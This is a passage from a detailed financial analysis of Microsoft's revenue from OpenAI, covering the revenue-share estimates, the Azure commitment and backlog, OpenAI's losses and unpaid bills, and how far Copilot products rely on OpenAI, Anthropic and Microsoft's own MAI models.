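| Double the previous six months | $26.3bn | $5.3bn | $18.8bn (78%) |

OpenAI's growth makes little difference to the estimate because Microsoft is assumed to receive only 20% of any extra sales. That 20% share is the weakest assumption. Zitron's leaked figures show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $454.7 million in the first half of 2025. That was about 11% of OpenAI's $4.3 billion in revenue, and 20% would have been $860 million.

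The Decoder says the gap exists because the leaked payments are net of what Microsoft sent back to OpenAI. This probably explains only part of it. Microsoft would have had to return about $405 million in six months to close the gap, but the audited accounts show only $303 million for the entire year. Perhaps the accounts leave out amounts that the companies set off against each other, or some of OpenAI's revenue is exempt from the revenue share. Zitron couldn't reconcile the numbers either.

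At an effective rate of 11%, the revenue share for fiscal 2026 would be only $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion. The full range of estimates for the revenue share is therefore about $2 billion to $5 billion, and computing and other services account for roughly 80% to 90% of the $24.1 billion. The timing is also uncertain, because Microsoft agreed in October 2025 to receive the payments over a longer period and hasn't explained how this affects the revenue it records each year.

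Leaving the middle estimate of the revenue share out of Microsoft's AI business would reduce OpenAI's share of that business from 70% to 57%.

The leaked figures for July to September 2025 cover the first quarter of fiscal 2026, so they can be used to check Microsoft's total for the year. OpenAI spent $4.1 billion that quarter on Azure inference and revenue-share payments, excluding training. The steady-growth reconstruction in the previous section put all of OpenAI's payments for the quarter at $4.2 billion, which leaves only about $0.1 billion for training. The actual total for the quarter was probably higher. If so, OpenAI's payments grew more slowly over the rest of the fiscal year than the reconstruction assumes. The leaked figures are easily compatible with a total of $24.1 billion for the year.

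### Is revenue from services worth more?

Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, argued in August that the source of the money should affect how investors value it. According to 杨, Ader would view the business more favourably if more of OpenAI's contribution came from services Microsoft supplied and less from the benefits of its investment. Microsoft records its investment gains separately and none of them are in the $24.1 billion, so Ader presumably meant the revenue share, which Microsoft gets from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from renting out machines.

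If 80% to 90% of the money pays for computing and other services, Microsoft does well on Ader's test. But a dollar of revenue share yields more profit than a dollar of computing. In the middle estimate, Microsoft receives $4.6 billion of revenue share at almost no cost. The $19.5 billion of services would bring in less gross profit than that if Microsoft's margin on them were below 24%.

Microsoft doesn't disclose this margin. Its company-wide gross margin was 68% in the quarter to March 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), but that includes software, which costs very little to copy. Renting out AI chips costs far more. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had spent more than $100 billion on the OpenAI partnership, largely on infrastructure and hosting. Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years* compares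 this with roughly $30 billion of revenue and concludes that the revenue offsets little of the spending.

This comparison is too harsh, because much of the $100 billion will keep earning revenue for years. Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over two to six years and of buildings over five to fifteen, and it can also rent the machines to someone else. Still, Wetter's figure shows how much Microsoft has to spend before it can earn service revenue, while the revenue share requires no similar spending.

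If OpenAI rented more computing from Amazon and less from Azure, Microsoft would lose computing revenue but would still collect its percentage of OpenAI's sales. In a joint statement with OpenAI in February, Microsoft (2026) said that this revenue share had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

Ader's argument is stronger for the years after 2030, when the revenue share ends. The $38 billion cap could end the payments sooner. If payments began counting towards the cap in July 2026 and OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% a year from the middle estimate, Microsoft would reach the cap in autumn 2029, or earlier if previous payments also count. Computing revenue has no such limit, so it deserves more credit as a long-term business, but only if Microsoft earns a decent margin on it.

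### Gains and losses on the stake

Microsoft has committed $13.0 billion to its investment in OpenAI. Its stake had fallen from about 27% to about 25% by June 2026. Microsoft reports the results of this investment under "other income (expense), net", below operating profit.

Microsoft uses a variant of the equity method called hypothetical liquidation at book value, because its rights in a liquidation of OpenAI differ from its ownership percentage. It calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in its accounts, and records the change in that amount as a gain or loss. When OpenAI loses money, its net assets shrink and Microsoft usually records a loss.

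New investment in OpenAI can produce a gain for Microsoft, even though it reduces Microsoft's percentage stake. Suppose, ignoring the special liquidation rights, that Microsoft owns 30% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, a claim worth $3 billion on paper. Other investors then put in $20 billion, and Microsoft's stake falls to 25%. Its claim is now a quarter of $30 billion, or $7.5 billion, so it records a "dilution gain" of $4.5 billion without selling anything or receiving any cash.

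Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI in fiscal 2026, mainly because of a dilution gain from OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation. It had recorded net losses of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024. Microsoft reported that the investment added $7.6 billion to its net income in the December 2025 quarter alone. This exceeds the full-year gain, so the investment must have lost money over the other three quarters combined.

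Between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, these results improved Microsoft's pre-tax profit by $11.3 billion but did not add to its sales. Measuring the growth of Microsoft's ordinary business requires excluding them, and Microsoft publishes adjusted figures that do so.

Business Chief put the market value of the stake much higher, at about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had invested. Microsoft's balance sheet listed all of its equity-method investments at only $12.0 billion in June 2026, so most of this increase has never appeared in its profits. In early 2023 Microsoft had aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). It has passed that target on paper, but would have to sell the shares to collect the money.

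### Is Microsoft being paid with its own money?

The charge of circular funding has a good deal of truth in it for the early years of the partnership. Wetter acknowledged in court that Microsoft had at one time contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity, GeekWire reported. With so little capital from anyone else, OpenAI must have paid for much of its computing with Microsoft's money.

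*Microsoft's OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years* (Nayar, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $23 billion renting Azure between 2023 and 2025. If the $17.2 billion of expenses for 2025 includes a 20% revenue share, about $14.6 billion of that year's bill was for computing and other services. That leaves roughly $8 billion of Azure rentals for 2023 and 2024. Microsoft's investment, which had reached $11.6 billion by September 2025, was large enough to have covered all of it.

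By fiscal 2026, OpenAI was paying Microsoft far more than Microsoft was investing in it. In the June quarter, Microsoft invested around $0.1 billion, while OpenAI probably paid Microsoft about $8 billion. OpenAI may still have had some of Microsoft's earlier investment unspent, but even all of that investment would have covered only half of the year's payments.

The revenue doesn't mean Microsoft has recovered its investment, though. Muppidi and Holmes estimated that Microsoft had "earned back more than double the capital it invested" in new revenue from services related to OpenAI's technology. That estimate includes sales of Copilot to other customers and doesn't subtract the cost of earning the revenue. Depending on Microsoft's margins, the profit could be a small fraction of the total.

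A better reason to worry about where OpenAI's money comes from is that its revenue covered only 38% of its expenses in 2025. If the same proportion applied to its Microsoft bill, OpenAI's customers paid for about $6.6 billion of the $17.2 billion, and the remaining $10.6 billion had to come from investors or savings. This division is rough because some of OpenAI's expenses didn't require cash, but it suggests that Microsoft was depending heavily on other investors to keep funding its largest AI customer. One of them may be Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. According to Foley, Amazon said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

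## Judging how secure OpenAI's payments are

Money that OpenAI raises from other investors helps Microsoft only if OpenAI spends it on Azure. OpenAI has committed to very large purchases from Microsoft, which makes some of Microsoft's future revenue fairly safe. But Microsoft has given up nearly all of its power to stop OpenAI from using other clouds, and OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns.

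### The $250 billion commitment

Until October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud orders, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any order for more computing capacity before taking it to another provider. In that month's agreement, Microsoft gave up this right in exchange for a fixed $250 billion of further Azure purchases.

How much of the $250 billion OpenAI will spend each year depends on the schedule, which neither company has announced. The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026) warns against assuming that the purchases stretch to 2032, when Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models ends. It also suggests that, unless OpenAI suddenly needs far more computing, its existing commitments may be all it plans to spend on Azure over seven years, which would make the $250 billion a maximum as well as a minimum.

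Spread evenly over seven years, $250 billion is about $36 billion a year, and OpenAI may already be buying almost that much. Microsoft recorded $10.0 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter. The revenue share probably made up $1.1 billion to $2.0 billion of that, using the 11% and 20% rates discussed earlier. That leaves $8.0 billion to $8.9 billion for computing and other services, or $32 billion to $36 billion a year.

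At that pace, OpenAI would use up the $250 billion in seven to eight years. The commitment therefore supports roughly the current level of Microsoft's OpenAI revenue, but it doesn't guarantee growth. A five-year contract would guarantee growth, because OpenAI would have to buy an average of $50 billion a year.

The April 2026 amendment left Microsoft with a preferred position but few firm rights over new orders. In its announcement, OpenAI called Microsoft its "primary cloud partner" and said its products would reach Azure before other clouds, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what they need. Read literally, this wording requires both conditions to apply before OpenAI can launch a product elsewhere first. Foley paraphrases the exception as Microsoft being unable or unwilling, which would be easier to meet.

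Shipping first on Azure guarantees Microsoft little computing revenue. The announcement sets no minimum period of exclusivity, so OpenAI could presumably launch a product on Azure and offer it on Amazon's cloud soon after. It also doesn't define "primary", and the rule about products doesn't cover where OpenAI trains its models.

The April announcement also doesn't mention the $250 billion, minimum annual purchases or any right to leave early. But under US accounting rules, a company can include a contract in its backlog only if the customer is bound by it and will probably pay, and it must exclude anything the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Microsoft included OpenAI's commitment, so it evidently considers that commitment binding.

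A binding contract can still change if both sides agree. In its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026), Microsoft cites its OpenAI partnership as an example of a strategic alliance and warns that such arrangements can be terminated early or renegotiated, and that the use of Azure it expects from its partners "may be delayed or reduced". Such warnings are routine, but Microsoft and OpenAI did rewrite their agreement twice in six months. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so if OpenAI were in trouble, Microsoft might prefer to give it more time to pay than to enforce the contract and damage its own investment.

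### Reading the backlog

Microsoft's backlog, formally its commercial remaining performance obligation, includes amounts customers have paid in advance and amounts Microsoft expects to bill later. The revenue share is probably not in it, since those payments depend on what OpenAI sells in future. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* gives the totals up to June 2026, and the October results add the last one:

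| End of | Backlog | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $368bn | |
| September 2025 | $392bn | +$24bn |
| December 2025 | $625bn | +$233bn |
| March 2026 | $627bn | +$2bn |
| June 2026 | $678bn | +$51bn |
| September 2026 | $677bn | −$1bn |

Microsoft's backlog jumped in the December quarter because of the October 2025 agreement. It rose by less than $250 billion, partly because Microsoft was also delivering on older contracts. OpenAI accounted for 45% of the December backlog, or about $281 billion.

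Reports after the July 2026 results put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog at nearly a third. Hood did not give that figure on the company's call, but she said the backlog excluding OpenAI had grown 25% over the year, which is enough to calculate a minimum for OpenAI's share.

Suppose OpenAI had x billion dollars in the June 2025 backlog. Everyone else then had 368 − x, which grew by 25%. OpenAI's portion in June 2026 was whatever remained of the $678 billion:

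678 − 1.25 × (368 − x) = 218 + 1.25x

If OpenAI accounted for none of the backlog in June 2025, its portion a year later was $218 billion, or 32% of the total. This is presumably where "nearly a third" comes from. But OpenAI was already a large Azure customer in June 2025, and every $10 billion it had in the backlog at that time adds $12.5 billion to the $218 billion.

A figure of $218 billion is also hard to reconcile with the $281 billion of six months earlier. In the steady-growth reconstruction, OpenAI paid Microsoft $14.6 billion between January and June 2026, of which perhaps $13 billion was for services that would reduce the backlog. That leaves about $50 billion of the $63 billion fall to be explained by something else, such as a cut in OpenAI's commitment, and neither company announced one.

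If OpenAI only used up part of its commitment and signed nothing new, its share of the backlog in June was about $268 billion, or 40% of the total. In that case, it must have had about $40 billion in the backlog in June 2025. The December figure of $281 billion implies a similar amount. Of that, $250 billion was new and $31 billion was left from older commitments, of which OpenAI had probably used about $8 billion between June and December.

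Hood's figures for new contracts don't quite settle which estimate is right. Commercial bookings, the value of contracts signed in a period, grew 18% in the June quarter excluding OpenAI but only 10% including it. OpenAI may have signed a sizeable contract in the same quarter of 2025, which would have raised the base for comparison and would support the higher estimate. A cut to its commitment in spring 2026 could also have lowered the growth figure that includes OpenAI. Without any report of a cut, a share a little under 40% seems more likely than one near a third.

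OpenAI's share fell mainly because other customers signed more contracts. Hood said all of the backlog's growth between March and June came from customers outside the frontier model companies. If OpenAI's portion did shrink from $281 billion to $268 billion, everyone else's grew from $344 billion to $410 billion in six months. This makes Microsoft's future sales less concentrated, but OpenAI's commitment would be almost as large as before.

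Microsoft expects to recognise about 30% of the June backlog, roughly $203 billion, within twelve months. OpenAI's orders probably fall later than the average, so its percentage is probably lower. Thirty per cent of OpenAI's $268 billion is $80 billion, twice what it would pay in a year at the September quarter's rate, even with the revenue share included. The part of the backlog due after more than twelve months also grew by 112% over the year, compared with 37% for the part due sooner, as one would expect after a customer signs a very large long-term contract.

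The backlog's annual growth rate is about to fall sharply. Microsoft reported growth of 73% for September 2026, measured against a quarter before the $250 billion was added. The December 2026 figure will be measured against $625 billion. If the backlog is still $677 billion, growth will drop to 8% even if no customer has cancelled anything.

### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI began spreading its work across several clouds before the April amendment. In summer 2025 it agreed to run some of its services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 it said it would buy 2 gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Data centres are usually measured by the electricity they can draw, and 2 gigawatts is twice what Microsoft added to its total capacity in the June quarter.

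OpenAI's largest known commitment is to Oracle, reportedly about $300 billion over roughly five years. Its first contract with Amazon, in November 2025, was for $38 billion over seven years, and the February deal added $100 billion over eight. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put the value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion in September 2025. Together these come to about $460 billion, well above the $250 billion for Azure. These are values at signing, and the companies may have revised them since.

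OpenAI can move some kinds of work more easily than others:

| Work | How easily OpenAI can move it |
|---|---|
| Training new models | Fairly easily between training runs, if another provider has a large enough group of connected chips |
| Answering ChatGPT users | Gradually, by sending a share of the requests to other data centres |
| Serving business customers | OpenAI has been free to use any cloud for all of its products since April 2026 |
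| Work on specialised chips | More slowly, because engineers have to adapt the software first |

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is probably most at risk in training. No customer is waiting for an answer while a model trains, so the location of the data centre matters little. When one training run ends, OpenAI can start the next with whichever provider has the best chips available. Research and development also made up 62% of OpenAI's Microsoft bill in 2025, though some of that was probably inference.

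Amazon also became the only outside cloud provider with the right to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform companies use to build and manage teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal, Foley writes, but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud.

A shortage of computing capacity slows any move away from Azure, because OpenAI can't transfer work to data centres that Amazon or Oracle has yet to build. Hood said in July that demand still exceeded supply, and that this was visible even in spot prices, the prices for computing rented at short notice. But the shortage also gives OpenAI a reason to look for more suppliers. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reports that Microsoft gave its scarce AI chips first to its own products, then to its own researchers,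 and last to Azure customers. That last group may have included OpenAI, Microsoft's largest AI customer.

Microsoft can compete for OpenAI's work on price. Its Maia 200 chip was running OpenAI models by July 2026, and Nadella said it delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the newest of Microsoft's other hardware. OpenAI might keep some work on Azure that it was free to move if the chip made staying cheaper.

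Buying elsewhere doesn't release OpenAI from its $250 billion Azure commitment. If the contract has annual minimums and OpenAI moved much of its work to Amazon, it would have to pay for both. Without minimums, OpenAI could buy less from Microsoft for several years and catch up later. Microsoft would then keep its backlog while its revenue fell, so a stable backlog isn't good evidence of stable revenue.

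### OpenAI's revenue and losses

In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft recorded about as much revenue from OpenAI as OpenAI took in from all its customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year, to $10 billion, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion.

OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion and adjusted loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion. Microsoft's $10.0 billion was about 48% of that, close to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's expenses in 2025. The percentage is approximate because an adjusted loss leaves out some costs, and the two companies may record the same purchase in different periods. But OpenAI clearly couldn't have paid Microsoft, its other suppliers and its staff from sales alone.

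More recent figures suggest that growth has slowed. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A widely reported figure of $70 billion from September counted sales through partners in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), so the lower figure does not mean that sales have since collapsed.

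If OpenAI's annualised revenue stays flat at $50 billion, the company would take in $12.5 billion in the December quarter, 25% more than it did between July and September. The rate rose during the earlier quarter, but the higher rate would apply to the whole of the December quarter.

OpenAI could struggle to pay Microsoft if its own revenue then stopped growing. In the reconstruction, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was growing by about 24% a quarter. At that pace it would reach $12.4 billion in the December quarter, almost exactly matching OpenAI's revenue, and $15.4 billion in the March quarter. OpenAI would need more from its investors every quarter to pay Microsoft. It could instead slow its purchases, since the $250 billion commitment probably doesn't require them to grow that fast.

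OpenAI's other contracts make it harder for the company to keep paying Microsoft. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle would average $60 billion a year over five years, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in November. Microsoft will have to compete with Oracle, Amazon and others for OpenAI's money. If Azure were its only large commitment, OpenAI could pay Microsoft at the current rate for a long time.

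### The case that OpenAI can keep paying

By its own accounting, OpenAI's losses come largely from building models and attracting customers. In 2025 its revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $5.6 billion. Some of the inference costs recorded as research may belong under the cost of serving customers, which would reduce that surplus. Still, a company can cut losses from research more easily than losses on every sale.

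OpenAI's losses are also shrinking relative to sales. Its expenses were 2.6 times its revenue in 2025 and about 2.1 times in the September 2026 quarter. The later figure is based on the adjusted loss, so the true improvement may be smaller. If revenue resumed its earlier growth and costs rose more slowly, OpenAI could pay for much more of its computing from sales within a year or two.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chip designer Nvidia. That would cover ten quarters of losses at the September quarter's rate, though OpenAI has presumably spent some of it already, and part of Amazon's investment depended on conditions. Even so, a sudden failure to pay in the next few quarters looks unlikely unless losses rise sharply or investors withhold money they have promised.

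OpenAI's planned stock market listing could raise more money, though flat revenue would make it harder to sell the shares at a high price. A listing might also help investors judge Microsoft's position by showing whether the Azure agreement includes annual minimums. Companies going public in the United States normally have to file their most important contracts, though they can black out some commercial terms.

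OpenAI could buy less from Microsoft even if it remains able to pay. If it ran short of money, research would be the obvious place to save, and research accounts for much of what it buys from Microsoft. Cutting those purchases might make OpenAI more likely to pay for the rest. A binding minimum would limit how far it could cut, which is another reason the unpublished schedule matters.

### Unpaid bills

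OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026 and $7.2 billion at the end of September. Microsoft had already recorded these receivables as revenue but had not yet collected them. They would be an early sign of trouble if OpenAI began to pay late.

A receivable can grow because the customer is buying more, so growth alone isn't a bad sign. Analysts therefore calculate days of sales outstanding, which is roughly how many days of sales remain unpaid. They divide the receivable by revenue for a period and multiply by the number of days in that period.

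| Date | Receivable | Revenue used | Days outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | $6.0bn | $24.1bn for the fiscal year | 91 |
| 30 June 2026 | $6.0bn | $8.1bn for the quarter (reconstructed) | 67 |
| 30 September 2026 | $7.2bn | $10.0bn for the quarter | 66 |

The full-year calculation gives a misleadingly high number because OpenAI was buying much more in June 2026 than in July 2025, and most of the unpaid bills were recent. Quarterly revenue gives a better comparison, and on that basis OpenAI took about as long to pay in September as in June. The June result depends on the reconstructed quarterly revenue of $8.1 billion. It would be 73 days if revenue was $7.5 billion, and 61 days if it was $9.0 billion.

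Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days. Customers usually receive the bill after they have used the service, so a result of 66 days does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is paying late. Suppose Microsoft bills OpenAI at the end of each month and gives it 60 days to pay. On 30 September, the bills for August and September would both be unpaid, and neither would be overdue. Two months of a $10.0 billion quarter come to $6.7 billion, or about $6.9 billion if the bills were rising steadily. The actual receivable was only slightly higher.

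The revenue share could easily explain the rest, since the longer payment period may keep some of it on Microsoft's books longer than an ordinary Azure bill.

The change in the receivable also shows roughly how much cash Microsoft collected. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the start of the September quarter and $7.2 billion at the end, and Microsoft recorded $10.0 billion of revenue from it during the quarter. OpenAI must therefore have paid about $8.8 billion, ignoring taxes, advance payments and any amounts the companies set off against each other. It was evidently able to pay this while making a large loss.

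If Microsoft's OpenAI revenue reaches $12.4 billion in the December quarter, a receivable of about $9 billion would mean that OpenAI was still paying as quickly as before, while one of $13 billion would mean that it was taking a month longer to pay.

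## Checking how far Microsoft's products rely on OpenAI's models

OpenAI could pay every bill on time even if no Microsoft product used its models. Where a payment falls in the 70% estimate depends on who pays, whichever model does the work:

| What happens | Who pays Microsoft | Where the payment counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains a model on Azure | OpenAI | The 70% |
| A law firm's Copilot answers with an OpenAI model | The law firm | The other 30% |
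| The same Copilot answers with Anthropic's Claude | The law firm | The other 30% |
| A developer uses an OpenAI model through Azure | The developer | The other 30% |
| Anthropic rents computing on Azure | Anthropic | The other 30% |
| A Microsoft engineer writes code with an OpenAI model | Nobody | Neither |

Microsoft usually says which models a product offers, but figures for how much customers use each model are scarce and mostly vague.

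### The models in each product

Microsoft 365 Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays The Information's account of how that changed. In summer 2025 customers complained that Copilot was buggy and did too little in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its Claude models. Microsoft's commercial chief objected to the price, since OpenAI's models cost nothing extra, but Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Claude did better at spreadsheet maths and slide design.

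Claude's role then grew quickly. According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, Microsoft first added Claude in September 2025, to the Researcher agent and to Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. In May 2026 Microsoft made Claude the default in Excel and PowerPoint. Two months later OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) that its new model family would become the "preferred model" in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat and Cowork, Copilot's workspace for long tasks. It is unclear how much "preferred" meant in practice. According to IDM, Microsoft had not said whether it would reverse the Claude defaults from May.

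The default is now often a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. In spring 2026, a Microsoft notice to administrators already listed "Auto" as the default in PowerPoint. Parekh writes that by October most Office users were leaving the choice to Copilot, and that the router picked the cheapest model that could do the job well enough. Some features use models from two suppliers at once. In Researcher, for example, Claude can check an OpenAI model's work.

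Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that OpenAI and Anthropic together still handled most of Microsoft 365 Copilot's traffic in July. No percentages are available, and the split between the two companies is unknown.

GitHub Copilot has the widest choice of models. Besides OpenAI's, it offers models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, the Chinese developer Moonshot and Microsoft itself, according to The Next Web. Its automatic picker can choose Microsoft's small coding model for everyday requests. In October 2026, GitHub released Copilot Fusion for harder work. It coordinates several models on one task, all of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026). In the firm's coding tests, Fusion scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 running in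 Anthropic's own tool, but cost $5.59 per task compared with $11.42.

The consumer Copilot, a free chatbot that competes with ChatGPT, is harder to assess. Microsoft began trying its own text model there in late 2025. McKay reported in *Microsoft is Bringing Anthropic's Claude to Office 365 Copilot* that the company had also tested models from Anthropic and xAI as possible replacements for OpenAI's. These tests don't show which model now answers most questions.

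Foundry, Azure's model catalogue, has no comparable default because developers choose a model for each application. It has more than 11,000 models, most of them built by others, though The Next Web's wording implies that Microsoft built them all. The catalogue's size is weak evidence of how much Microsoft relies on OpenAI, since a few models could account for nearly all the use. Microsoft (2026) made GPT-5.6 generally available in Foundry in July, the same month the model went into Office.

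### The licence through 2032

Microsoft can build OpenAI's technology into its products because it has a licence through 2032 to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products. The October 2025 agreement extended the licence to models OpenAI might build after reaching AGI, and excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft's rights include the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running them, so it can run the models in its own data centres without sending requests to OpenAI.

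The licence became non-exclusive in April 2026, which lets OpenAI grant similar rights to other companies but doesn't remove any models from Copilot. Microsoft lost an advantage in selling OpenAI's models, because businesses can now also get them from Amazon.

AI developers normally charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Microsoft pays Anthropic this way for Claude, but pays no such fee for the OpenAI models it runs itself. Parekh therefore says Microsoft can run them "for free", which is a little misleading because it still has to supply the chips and electricity. While Azure is short of capacity, any chip Microsoft uses to answer Copilot questions is one it can't rent to a customer. But Microsoft has to pay for computing whichever model it runs, and Claude's price also includes Anthropic's profit margin.

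This explains why Lamanna's teams shifted more of the work in Copilot's agent mode, which carries out longer tasks, back to OpenAI during 2026 as its models caught up with Anthropic's. Microsoft was still on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year. If Claude did a quarter of Copilot's work for that money, moving the rest to Claude at the same prices would cost another $6 billion a year, before subtracting the computing Microsoft would save. The true fraction is unknown, but the example shows how the licence could be worth billions even with a good substitute available.

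Since July, Microsoft has also used some OpenAI models on OpenAI's servers. It runs its own copies of GPT-5.6 but also sends requests to the model through OpenAI's API. Microsoft told administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that it would switch this on automatically on 24 July unless they opted out. A subprocessor is an outside company that handles customers' data for Microsoft. The company says the arrangement allows faster updates, so holding the weights apparently doesn't always get a new model into Office as quickly as Microsoft would like. It presumably pays OpenAI for these requests, though the announcement gives no price.

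### Jay Parikh's memo

Parikh's group includes GitHub and the Visual Studio programming tools. In his August 2026 memo, he made GPT-5.6 Sol the staff default in GitHub Copilot and gave cost as the reason. He wrote that moving more work to OpenAI's models "helps us get greater value from our token investment". He didn't claim that Sol, the top model in its family, was better than Claude.

The same message set limits on spending. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reported it first. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as much AI as possible with little regard for the results. Microsoft had given each division a token budget. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* describes the new default as cheaper than the old one. OpenAI's flagship would be an odd choice for most companies trying to save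 money, but Microsoft has a licence to run it.

The savings could be considerable across thousands of engineers. At the $11.42 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Opus 5.5, an engineer who ran ten such tasks on each of 220 working days would use about $25,000 of AI a year. Microsoft would save less than that per engineer, since it may well get a discount and would still need computing power to run OpenAI's model.

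The memo is weaker evidence that Microsoft can't do without OpenAI. A spokesperson said engineers could switch to another model at any time, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying CNBC's report. Parikh also wrote that CoreAI would change the default as models and products changed. If OpenAI's models became unavailable, Microsoft's engineers could carry on working with Claude the same day, but at a higher price.

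### Microsoft's own models

Stan credits the 2025 renegotiation with OpenAI for freeing Microsoft to build competing models. Microsoft had already released two in August 2025, shortly before the October agreement, and has added many since:

| Released | Main MAI models | Where Microsoft has used them |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Voice-1 (speech), 1-preview (text) | Consumer Copilot |
| Before June 2026 | Image-1 and Image-2, Transcribe-1 (speech to text) | Bing, PowerPoint, tests in Teams |
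| June 2026 | Thinking-1 (reasoning), Code-1-Flash, Image-2.5, Voice-2, Transcribe-1.5 | GitHub Copilot, and Excel with further training |
| Between June and November 2026 | Cyber 1 Flash (security), Code 1.1 Flash, Image 2.6 | GitHub Copilot for the coding model |
| 17 November 2026 | Code 2, Code 2 Flash, Cyber 2 Flash, Image 2.7, Realtime 1 (spoken conversation), Decision 1.1 | GitHub Copilot for the two coding models |

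Most of these do one kind of work. Thinking-1 was Microsoft's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before answering. Microsoft said in June that people preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). By November Anthropic had reached Opus 5.5, while Microsoft's website still listed Thinking-1 as its model for complex reasoning. So Microsoft appears to be further behind in general reasoning than in the specialised tasks it has concentrated on.

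Coding is where it has come closest. On 17 November, in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), the company put MAI Code 2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% of that of Claude Opus 5.5. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, reports, and the differences in cost are much larger:

| Model | Average cost per coding task |
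|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.31 |

Code 2's score is 96% of Opus 5.5's, but the tasks it fails could be the ones for which customers pay for the most capable model. The score therefore doesn't show that Code 2 can replace Opus for 96% of the work. Still, many programming requests are routine, and saving 95% on those is attractive. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* also reports that 64% of users preferred the interfaces Code 2 designed to those from GPT-6.1 Sol.

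Microsoft says the smaller Code 2 Flash costs 65% as much as OpenAI's comparable GPT-6 Luna, and it solved 61.0% of tasks on average across three tests, against 55.1% for Luna. 吴 notes that Code 2 Flash's cost of $0.052 per task includes a 50% promotional discount. If the comparison with Luna uses that price, as it seems to, Code 2 Flash would cost about 30% more than Luna once the promotion ends.

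Microsoft's results in Excel may matter more than the benchmarks, because they come from real use. The company trained its June coding model further on spreadsheet tasks. The resulting model matched GPT-5.6 in user feedback on the most common tasks, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). It can also run on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips. Microsoft planned to take the same approach with Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat.

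In these announcements, Microsoft presents the models mostly as a way to cut costs. It wants them to be cheap enough for customers to run AI agents continuously, and small enough to take over common tasks from larger models. Microsoft also says in *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) that it trained this coding model from scratch, without using the output of other companies' models, so a dispute with OpenAI shouldn't affect its right to use the model.

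So far the MAI models have replaced only a small part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work in Office. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that in July 2026 they were handling "tens of thousands of prompts" that had previously gone to outside models in programs such as Excel and Outlook, while Copilot processed many millions a week. If both figures were weekly and "many millions" meant at least five million, the MAI share was below 2%. The shift was further along in GitHub Copilot, where millions of developers had used Code-1-Flash by late July, seven weeks after its launch, although that figure counts people who tried the model and not how much work it did for them. The Office and GitHub figures both predate Code 2.

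### Anthropic and open-weight models

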